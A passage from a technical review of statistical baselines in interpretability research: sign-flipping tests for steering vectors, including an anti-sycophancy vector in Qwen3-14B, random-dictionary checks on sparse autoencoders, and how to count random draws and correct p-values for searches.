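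The p-value is valid only if each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign without a real effect. This is the exchangeability assumption. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* gives the corresponding conditions for regression. Shuffling is valid if the errors are exchangeable, and flipping signs is valid if they are independent and symmetric. For a steering vector, swapping the labels in any pair must leave the joint distribution of the differences unchanged. Paraphrases of one question are not independent, so a researcher should flip their signs together.

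Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, prove that tests of this kind are valid when the allowed transformations form a group. Here, that means the set includes leaving every sign unchanged, and applying any two flips from the set in a row gives another flip in the set. We then get the same collection of results whichever version of the data we start from, so under exchangeability the real result is equally likely to have any rank. A random sample from the full set of flips also works, and sampling is necessary because 100 pairs have about 10³⁰ combinations of signs, too many to try them all.

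If exactly half of the signs must be positive, the allowed sign flips no longer form a group, because they exclude the all-positive case that leaves the original data unchanged. Hemerik and Goeman warn that the equivalent restriction on permutations tends to give far too many false positives.

A low p-value is evidence against exchangeability, but any consistent difference between the two members of a pair can produce one, not only the intended concept. For example, if every positive answer is longer than its negative counterpart, flipping the signs randomises length along with the concept, so the test cannot separate their effects.

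### An anti-sycophancy vector against shuffled copies

Luo and colleagues used sign flipping to test their anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. Across 128 items, the vector changed the difference between the logits of two possible answers by an average of 4.23. They compared this with the three families of 320 random directions described earlier, all at the same KL divergence on neutral prompts.

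They decided in advance that the vector had to beat each family with an adjusted p-value below 0.01.

| Family | 95th percentile of mean effect | Draws with an effect of at least 4.23 | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
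| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The vector narrowly failed against the sign-flipped directions. Four of the 320 draws scored above it, so counting the vector itself as one of the possible results gives p = (4 + 1)/(320 + 1), or 0.0156. It would have passed with only two draws above it, or at the more common and less strict threshold of 0.05, so the failure is not good evidence that the labels made no difference.

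Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do little harm on individual items, which they measured by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. This was −1.5, so at least seven items moved 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The vector failed this requirement against all three families, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. They treat the failure as inconclusive because they had not measured how often this part of the test would detect a vector that met the requirement.

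Even if the vector had passed this test, there would have been another possible explanation. In the pairs used to build it, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so flipping a pair reversed both the attitude to the user and the first word. A vector that only made the model more likely to begin with "No" could therefore have outperformed the sign-flipped directions, much as Gao and colleagues' vectors outperformed random ones by pushing the model towards particular answer letters.

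### Why shuffling leaves so much alignment

The four sign-flipped directions that beat the steering vector were near copies of it, with cosine similarities as high as 0.93. Sign flipping often produces such near copies, and a short derivation shows why.

Let u be the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and let aᵢ = dᵢ·u be the component of pair i's difference along it. With random signs εᵢ, the shuffled average is

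w = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ,

and its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢaᵢ. The signs are independent and average zero, so the products of different terms average zero. The variance of this component is therefore Σaᵢ²/n², which makes its standard deviation the root mean square of the aᵢ divided by √n.

The same argument gives the typical length of w. Its average squared length is Σ‖dᵢ‖²/n², so its length is roughly the root mean square of the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ divided by √n. The cosine of w with u is the component divided by the length, and the two factors of √n cancel:

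standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = √(Σaᵢ²) / √(Σ‖dᵢ‖²).

Luo and colleagues call A a construction diagnostic. A² is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along the steering vector. Calculating A requires only the stored differences.

For example, suppose each difference has a component of length 3 along a direction shared by all pairs, and a component of length 4 whose direction is unrelated across pairs. Each difference has length 5, and A is about 0.6. Averaging 100 differences with their correct signs preserves the shared component of 3 and reduces the unrelated component to about 0.4. With random signs, the shared component typically shrinks to about 0.3 and the unrelated component is still about 0.4, so the average has a length of about 0.5.

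Shuffling the labels removes most of the vector's length. A fair comparison has to match the strengths of the shuffled and original vectors, which means multiplying the shuffled vector by about six, including its component along the shared direction.

With 10,000 pairs, the shared component would typically fall to 0.03 and the unrelated part to 0.04, but rescaling would restore both, and A would still be 0.6. More pairs do reduce A when the differences have nothing in common, because A is then about 1/√n.

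The formula is an approximation. In this example, the exact standard deviation for many pairs is about 0.51, because shuffled vectors with a large shared component also tend to be longer. For the anti-sycophancy vector, the formula gives 0.606 and the measured value was 0.577. Luo and colleagues also simulated shuffled vectors for three sets of pairs at seven layers each. The correlation between A and the simulated standard deviation was 0.979, and the average error was 0.075. The standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so substantial alignment was normal in these data, though all came from two related series of Qwen models.

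In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference, every shuffled average is a multiple of that difference. After rescaling, it is either the original vector or its opposite. About half of the shuffled vectors would tie with the tested one, giving a p-value of about 0.5, so a perfectly consistent concept vector could never pass the test.

This is a serious problem because consistency is usually a good sign. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied 36 behaviour datasets and found that steering was more reliable when the pair differences pointed in similar directions. It measures this similarity with an average cosine, which is close to A when the differences have similar lengths. The vectors most likely to work will therefore tend to be the ones whose shuffled copies resemble them most.

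One alternative is to compare lengths before rescaling. In the example, the correctly labelled average has a length of about 3, against 0.5 for the shuffled ones, and more pairs would widen the gap. This is a good test of whether the pairs agree, but not of whether the vector changes behaviour. Another option is to remove the tested direction from every shuffled vector, which eliminates the alignment. But the shuffled vectors then no longer come from the same procedure as the tested one, so exchangeability no longer justifies the p-value.

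Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. A reader can then tell whether a failure came from directions unlike the tested vector or from near copies of it.

### How the effect changes with alignment

Luo and colleagues also used their 960 random directions to examine how much of the effect depends on the exact direction. They grouped the directions by their cosine with the steering vector and averaged the effects in each group. The table shows most of the groups.

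| Average cosine with the steering vector | Effect, as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector share only about 9% of its squared length, but they produced 73% of its effect. Isotropic directions produced 26.5%.

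Much of that 73% may not come from alignment. If alignment alone mattered, directions with opposite cosines should have opposite effects, but at cosines of 0.49 and −0.49 the effects were 85% and −17%. Half the difference between them, 51%, reverses with the direction, and the remaining 34% is an increase that occurs either way. By the same calculation, the part that reverses is 14% at a cosine of 0.12, about 89% at 0.9, and 96% at 1, where the exact opposite of the steering vector had an effect of −3.90.

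The part of the effect that reverses with the sign of the push is thus close to proportional to the cosine. At a cosine of 0.3, it would be roughly a third of the full effect, and the rest of the 73% would be an increase that doesn't depend on the sign. This increase may occur because the model initially favoured the sycophantic answers, so any disruption that evened out its preferences raised the score. The decomposition is rough because the groups contain different mixtures of the three families. Matching the KL also required longer pushes along some directions than others, so a cosine of 0.3 need not mean a push 0.3 times as far along the steering vector.

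Reversing the steering vector reverses its effect, which supports the claim that its direction matters. But directions about 26° away worked 97% as well, so the results don't show that the vector's direction is the only or best one for the behaviour. The difference is too small to identify one of these directions as the one the model uses.

A related experiment gives more direct evidence that the steering vector is not unique. Luo and colleagues built directions with chosen cosines to the behaviour gradient, the direction in which the score initially rises fastest. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 to the gradient had an average effect of 4.27, slightly more than the steering vector's 4.23 at the same KL. The steering vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.15.

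Luo and colleagues measured the relationship between effect and alignment for one behaviour, at one layer of one model, with one method of building the vector. They analysed it after seeing the main results, and they observed the cosines instead of assigning them. The shape of the relationship could be quite different in other settings.

### Positive controls with balanced signs

A vector's failure on a test is more informative if other vectors can pass it. Luo and colleagues later tested one vector that makes a model continue English text in French, which should be an easy case, and another that makes its text less toxic. They used Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 test items and 999 random directions from each family. The language vector passed every requirement in both models. The detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

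These results show that all the requirements can be met, including the limit on harm to individual items. But the sign-flipped baseline differed from the one the anti-sycophancy vector had failed to beat. Luo and colleagues gave every block of 16 pairs exactly eight positive and eight negative signs, rather than choosing each sign independently.

Balanced signs cancel whatever all the pairs have in common. In the earlier example, the shared component of 3 would disappear, leaving shuffled vectors almost perpendicular to the original instead of at typical cosines of 0.5 or 0.6. In real data the components vary from pair to pair, so some alignment would remain, and Luo and colleagues caution that A doesn't apply to this design. Still, the positive controls probably had a much easier baseline to beat, so they don't show that a good vector can beat independently flipped ones.

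Balanced signs also lack the group property that Hemerik and Goeman require, so their proof doesn't guarantee that the p-values are valid. None of the three passes survived a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10 either. In the usual notation, this allows the two orientations of a pair to have probabilities of about 52% and 48% instead of exactly 50% each.

### New questions and free text

A shuffled baseline tests a vector on one set of items, but testing it on new items can show more about what it does. Luo and colleagues repeated the anti-sycophancy study with factual claims from another dataset, using 512 examples to build vectors and 1,024 to test them. The vector moved the score 0.37 in the intended direction in Qwen3-14B, produced no reliable improvement in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and moved the score 0.13 in the wrong direction in Gemma-3-27B. The share of correct choices did not reliably improve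 in any of the three models, and none met all the requirements.

They then presented each of 64 facts twice, once with a user asserting a wrong answer and once with a user asserting the right one. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, the vector raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, which is the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. But in three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. Those vectors seem to have made the model disagree with the user whether the user was right or wrong.

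Sign flipping could not have separated these explanations. If the positive examples always disagree with the user, shuffling their labels randomises disagreement and factual accuracy together. Separating the two requires prompts in which the accurate answer agrees with the user.

The exception was Qwen when it chose between complete answers. In free-text answers rated by three people, Qwen's rate of correct statements to mistaken users rose by only 1.6 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek's rose by 17.2 points, with no sign of harm when the user was right. The choice scores favoured Qwen but the written answers DeepSeek, so neither measure could have replaced the other.

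### Reading other shuffled-label results

The average effect of shuffled steering vectors can be close to zero even if individual ones have large effects, because a vector and its opposite are equally likely and their effects largely cancel. The number of shuffled vectors that did at least as well as the tested one is more informative than the average.

This cancellation does not occur with ablation, because removing a direction and removing its opposite are the same operation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used ablation to study whether a language model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. The prompts included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

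Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted which option the expert had named, removed them from the activations, and measured how the start of the explanation changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing them had 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. In all three repetitions, this was more than the effect of removing covariance-matched random directions. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled option labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, with edits of similar size. Eftekharizadeh had set a limit of 50%, and concluded that the experiment had not established that the explanation used the expert's choice.

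The expert's choice may account for more than the remaining 24 to 39%, because the scrambled directions are combinations of the same activation differences and may retain much of the original direction, as the sign-flipped anti-sycophancy vectors did. Their cosines with the original direction would help show how much they retain. Scrambling also changed which options the fitting procedure compared with each other, so Eftekharizadeh describes the comparison as a stress test that doesn't isolate the option's identity.

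A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the same criterion when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the direction with its value under a different expert choice. But the edits along the real direction were almost three times as large as those along the scrambled ones, even though all the directions had length 1. The larger edits could explain the larger effect, so a label-shuffled baseline needs a check on edit size as well as on the cosines.

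## Testing sparse autoencoders against random dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns tens of thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, so there are no labels to shuffle for a baseline. Researchers search these directions for ones that match a concept. A fair baseline is therefore a whole dictionary of random directions, put through the same search and tests.

### How close the nearest random direction comes

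Suppose a dictionary holds m uniformly random directions in d dimensions. The cosine between each direction and a fixed target is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d. The direction nearest the target has the largest cosine, whose median is about z/√d, where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability (ln 2)/m.

For 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, z is about 4.28 and 1/√d is 1/48, so the median cosine with the nearest direction is about 0.09. The cosine exceeds 0.10 only about 5% of the time. A million directions would raise the median only to about 0.10.

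Even a very large random dictionary usually has no direction within 80° of a given target. The nearest direction can be much closer if the activations use few dimensions. If the target and the dictionary both lay in the same 50 evenly used dimensions, the nearest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.56 with the target.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a similar chance value for comparing two dictionaries. The score is the average cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. The formula came within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. For a small transformer with 128 dimensions, separately trained dictionaries scored 0.73, which was 2.44 times the chance value of about 0.30. A reader who expected unrelated dictionaries to score zero might take 0.30 for partial agreement.

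A random direction can also score well without being close to any feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators read the sentences that scored highest along a direction and looked for a common pattern. They found one for 82% of random directions and 80% of BERT's own coordinates, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The highest-scoring sentences along any direction tend to come from the same region of activation space, so they often have something in common.

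### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps its dictionary directions at their random starting values, while the encoder learns how to use them.
- The **frozen encoder** keeps random encoder weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each direction. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.
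- The **soft-frozen decoder** starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They tried both isotropic and covariance-matched starting directions for each baseline. Their main results use whichever worked better, which was covariance-matched for the frozen decoder and isotropic for the other two.

The main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with further tests on layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each dictionary had 32 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens of web text.

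Korznikov and colleagues measured explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces) and ran three other tests. To test interpretability, they scored automated explanations of what activates each direction, as Heap and colleagues did. For sparse probing, they picked the direction whose activity differed most between two classes of text and measured how accurately a classifier could separate the classes using that direction alone. For causal editing, they copied selected coefficients from one prompt to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

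The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. The interpretability score also appears to come from the soft-frozen decoder, though the main text gives it as 0.88. The table shows results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with an average of 160 active directions per token.

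| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one direction | Probing, five directions | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

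No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen decoder does well at editing but is worse at probing than either frozen decoder, and the frozen decoders are much worse at editing.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value has 64% of its squared length along that starting value. The other 36% is free to point anywhere else, which allows a rotation of about 37°. If the starting direction has a cosine of c with some target, the largest cosine it can reach is

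0.8c + 0.6√(1 − c²).

For the nearest of 73,728 random directions, c is about 0.09 and the formula gives a cosine of 0.67. Even a direction that starts perpendicular to the target can reach 0.6. Finding a cosine of 0.67 by search alone would take roughly 10²⁹⁹ random directions. Each direction in the dictionary can move towards a different target, so training can give the whole dictionary a large learned component.

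Korznikov and colleagues argue that this baseline is very unlikely to align with real features beyond chance. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that an arbitrary feature has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. The calculation is correct, but it only rules out cosines that high. Weaker alignment can still be far above chance (a cosine of 0.67 is about 32 standard deviations above zero) and can be enough for a large effect. In Luo and colleagues' study of an anti-sycophancy vector, directions with an average cosine of 0.69 to the vector had 91% of its effect.

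The limit of 0.8 was based partly on how an ordinary SAE trains. A tenth of the way through training, most of its decoder directions still had cosines near 0.8 with their starting values, but the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore more like an SAE stopped early than like a random dictionary.

The soft-frozen decoder is still useful for checking whether a test can detect what later training adds. In Liu's small transformer, reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between separately trained dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. If the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on a test, that test may not detect such late improvements.

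### The strictly frozen versions

When the probe uses one direction, the frozen decoder scores within 0.029 of the trained SAE, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in the comparison. But sparse probing and the interpretability test depend only on when a direction is active, which the encoder determines. This baseline's encoder is still trained, so its score shows only that a good detector doesn't need a learned decoder direction. Random detectors could still work worse than learned ones.

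The frozen encoder, whose detectors are random, is a more direct test of that. It scores 0.638 on probing, where guessing scores 0.5, so it keeps about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Only about 30% of its directions score above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averages 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in such a large dictionary, some directions will correlate with a concept by chance. The nearest-direction calculation gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose two classes are six standard deviations apart along a concept direction, with equal noise in every direction. A classifier using that direction would be 99.9% accurate, and one using a direction with a cosine of 0.09 to it would be about 61% accurate. The frozen encoder's 64% is close to this, but the agreement may be a coincidence because real activations have uneven variance.

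Causal editing needs a different reference point. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. For example, one baseline on Llama failed to train, explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing.

On layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 above, and the covariance-matched frozen decoder 0.05 above. The frozen decoder's best score at other sparsity levels was 0.62, a gain of 0.12, which is about half the trained SAE's gain.

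| Site, BatchTopK | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Strictly frozen versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.400 to 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.491 to 0.493 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.482 to 0.492 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats layer 12 as the informative site because scores at the other two cluster near 0.5. At those two sites, the trained SAEs barely improve on doing nothing, so a baseline can come close to them without achieving much. But the order is the same at both of these sites, with the strictly frozen versions slightly below 0.5 and the other two versions slightly above. On Llama, Korznikov and colleagues found that all the strictly frozen versions scored significantly lower than the trained SAE, while the soft-frozen decoder did not. The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs on causal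 editing is therefore supported only by the soft-frozen baseline, whose decoder can learn a large part of each direction.

### Recovering a known dictionary

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. The most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. Each SAE had 3,200 directions and was set to use about 20 at a time, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. The nearest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.34 with a feature.

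Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7 to 9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 297 and JumpReLU 225, and both explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered at most three features each.

This is strong evidence that high explained variance doesn't guarantee the right dictionary, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because one simple design recovered almost everything from the same data. TopK and BatchTopK differ only slightly, in that TopK uses a fixed number of directions for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

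The 9% figure also weights rare and common features equally. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, and under the distribution used here, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences. An SAE could therefore describe more than half of the feature activity correctly while missing 91% of the features.

The artificial data may also be harder than real activations. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference between them makes dozens of inactive features look as strong as a typical active one. With 160 of 73,728 features active at equal strength in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives about five such inactive features. However, the artificial features occurred independently, and Korznikov and colleagues think more realistic correlations would be unlikely to help the autoencoders. They got a similar ranking of autoencoder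 designs on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active directions, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest learned direction was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

A researcher can also train the SAE normally on a network with random weights, instead of freezing the SAE. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia models and found similar explanation scores for trained and random networks. The gap between the two was clearer in their smallest model, with 70 million parameters, than in their largest, with 6.9 billion.

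Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has sparse structure and that random networks preserve it. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and only a few entries of z are non-zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, now columns of WD, that an SAE can look for. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to add sparse structure, since their outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more for transformers.

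A high score on an untrained network therefore doesn't mean the SAE has failed. It may have correctly found that one direction responds to the word "nature", which is easy to describe and predict. A reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the automated scoring, noting that all three of the sampled random-network features it discusses respond to a single token.

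Tests with stricter success criteria can distinguish the two kinds of network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a large gap for transformers trained on chess, measured by how well SAE features captured the state of the board. Single-token features would not be enough to capture the board state, because it depends on the whole sequence of moves.

### Doubt about the metrics or about the features

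The case against the metrics is strong, and it doesn't depend only on frozen baselines. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the SAEBench metrics on synthetic data and found that two should not be used. On one of them, a perfect SAE, built from the true features with their exact coefficients, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues used neither metric, but the audit also found problems with sparse probing. Probing accuracy was above 99% for every synthetic SAE, even though the average cosine between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Similar probing accuracies therefore can't show that two dictionaries are equally good.

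Several stricter tests separate trained features from random ones, so the case that trained features are no better is much weaker. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They changed the model's answer by removing a few active features and adding a few from another prompt. Limiting the number of changes matters, because replacing enough random directions can reproduce almost any activation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a frozen decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries on this test. But the trained SAEs did worse than dictionaries built from labelled examples.

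Trained features also tend to reappear when the SAE is trained again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. On average, a feature had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other SAEs. If the other SAE were replaced with 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the nearest would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the feature. The features that reappeared most often carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and next-token prediction. Features that rarely reappeared had little effect individually, but together they lay mostly in lower-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. SAEs trained with different seeds may therefore use different directions to represent the same part of activation space.

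Features that point in similar directions can still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether removing a feature from one SAE has the same effect as removing its match from another. Of 512 matched pairs, 54 passed in one setting, 230 in another and 356 in a third. None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed. This control randomises only the matches between trained features, so it shows that the matches are meaningful but doesn't test whether training was needed to find such features.

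*SAE-Audit* (2026) studied features that predict clinical trial outcomes, using a more fully random baseline with a random matrix in place of the encoder and no training. On its three measures of how well a short name fits a feature, SAE features scored 46%, 23% and 25%, while random directions scored 20%, 6% and 4%. Trained features can therefore score clearly higher than random ones on tests of automated descriptions when the test is demanding and the baseline is fully random.

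We can reasonably conclude that explained variance, average explanation scores and single-direction probing are poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's features, but the frozen baselines don't show that it has found none. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are not a verdict on SAEs in general. Beating a random dictionary is also a low standard for practical use. In the studies reviewed by *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, SAEs did worse on average than logistic regression at detecting concepts, and were not competitive with simpler methods at steering.

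For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data, with several seeds where possible, and comparing the SAE with them on each metric separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU. A paper that follows this advice should report the strictly frozen and soft-frozen scores separately, instead of taking the best baseline for each metric. It should also report the score from guessing or from an edit that does nothing, and measure how far the soft-frozen directions moved.

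## Choosing the number of draws, correcting for searches and reporting

Outperforming 100 random directions is better evidence than outperforming five, but only if the random directions got the same advantages as the tested one, such as a search for each direction's best layer.

### The p-value from random draws

Suppose a researcher measures B random directions, and b of them have an effect at least as large as the tested direction's. The p-value is

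p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If the tested direction were no different from the B random ones, it would be equally likely to have any of the B + 1 ranks, so the probability that it ranks in the top b + 1 would be (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the same formula for shuffled labels, provided that no shuffle repeats another or the original labelling.

Many researchers leave out the added ones and report b/B. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this usually produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The shortcut can also give a p-value of zero, which no correction for multiple tests can raise. If a researcher ran 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. A search through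 30,000 SAE directions would have the same problem.

With the correct formula, a test with few draws is still valid, but the number of draws sets a minimum p-value. Correcting for several tests raises that minimum. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K, the next smallest by K − 1, and so on. With 100 draws and three baseline families, the smallest possible corrected value is 3/101, or 0.0297, however large the effect. Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01, so they increased their draws from 100 to 320.

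| Random draws | Smallest possible p | Smallest after correcting for three tests | If no draw matches the tested direction, share of random directions that still could (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0297 | 3% |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 | 0.9% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

A researcher needs at least K/α − 1 draws to reach a corrected threshold α with K tests. More draws than this are better. With 320 draws and three tests, a single random direction scoring above the tested one would double the corrected p-value from its minimum to 0.019. With 999 draws, the corrected p-value would still be 0.009 if two random directions scored higher.

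### What five random vectors can show

Five random vectors are usually too few to show that a tested vector is unusual. Even if it beats all five, up to 45% of random vectors might do as well. Five vectors are more useful for refuting a strong claim, such as that fewer than 1% of random vectors do as well as the tested vector. If one of the five does, that claim is unlikely to be true.

A small number of draws can be convincing if the tested effect is far outside their range. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* removed 15 random subspaces at each layer, so ranks alone couldn't give a p-value below 1/16. But removing the learned subspaces changed the models' decisions, on average, 147 to 319 times as much as removing the random ones. Such random subspaces would rarely match the learned ones unless their effects had a very strange distribution. Gao and colleagues used only five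 random vectors, but the standardised advantage of their steering vectors was between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever one they used as the control.

This argument depends on an assumption about the distribution's shape. It also requires at least two random vectors, because one gives no information about how much they vary.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows the problem with using a single random vector as a baseline. The study steered an OLMo model towards and away from social events in stories. At one strength, steering towards them scored 23.7 percentage points above the random vector, and steering away scored 17.8 points below it. But the random vector lowered the score by 6.6 points compared with no steering. Measured against no steering, the two effects are about +17.1 and −24.4 points, so steering away now looks stronger than steering towards. Without more random vectors, we can't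 tell whether the 6.6-point drop is typical of random vectors or specific to this one.

### Why the direction is the unit

Running more prompts does not solve this problem. The drop in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* has a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 11.2 points, calculated from 100 random seeds for text generation. The interval describes how much the result for this vector might change with new seeds, but not how much it might change with another random vector.

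Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one thing as independent cases. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated network, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. It recommends summarising each independent run with one number and computing statistics across those numbers.

In a random baseline, each random direction's score is its average over the prompts. Five random vectors tested on 1,000 prompts therefore produce 5,000 measurements but only five values for the null distribution. More prompts make those values more precise, but the smallest possible p-value is still 1/6.

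Prompts are the right unit of analysis for claiming that a vector's effect will hold on new prompts. Several replies to the same prompt are not independent. Nadaf sampled up to three pairs of replies for some prompts and averaged the results within each prompt before doing any statistics. If the three results for a prompt were nearly identical, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about √3, or 1.7.

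### Why a t-test on the mean is different

A t-test can show that a tested vector's effect differs from the average effect of random vectors, but not that the tested vector is unusual. Suppose 100 random vectors have effects with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tested vector has an effect of 0.06. The standard error of the mean is 0.05/√100 = 0.005, so the tested vector is eight standard errors above the mean, and a t-test would give a tiny p-value.

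But the tested vector's effect is only 0.8 standard deviations above the random vectors' mean. If the effects are roughly normal, about 21% of random vectors have a larger effect. With 10,000 random vectors, the tested vector would be 80 standard errors above the mean, but about 21% of them would still have a larger effect. To test whether the vector is unusual, the researcher should report its rank among the random vectors.

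Comparing means is reasonable if the claim is about a method. To show that contrastive vectors generally work better than random ones, a researcher could build vectors for 30 concepts and compare their average effect with that of 30 random vectors, counting each vector as one case.

### Correcting for a search

Searching through enough layers, strengths or SAE directions will usually turn up something that looks significant. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because they had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

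*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT language model with random weights. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and correlated each principal component at each layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the model had never learned anything about sentiment. If 32 layers gave independent results, at least one would pass that threshold by chance 81% of the time.

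The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) tested 850 directions, which raised the required t-statistic to about 4.0. None of its 100 random unit vectors passed, which is a useful check but is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3%.

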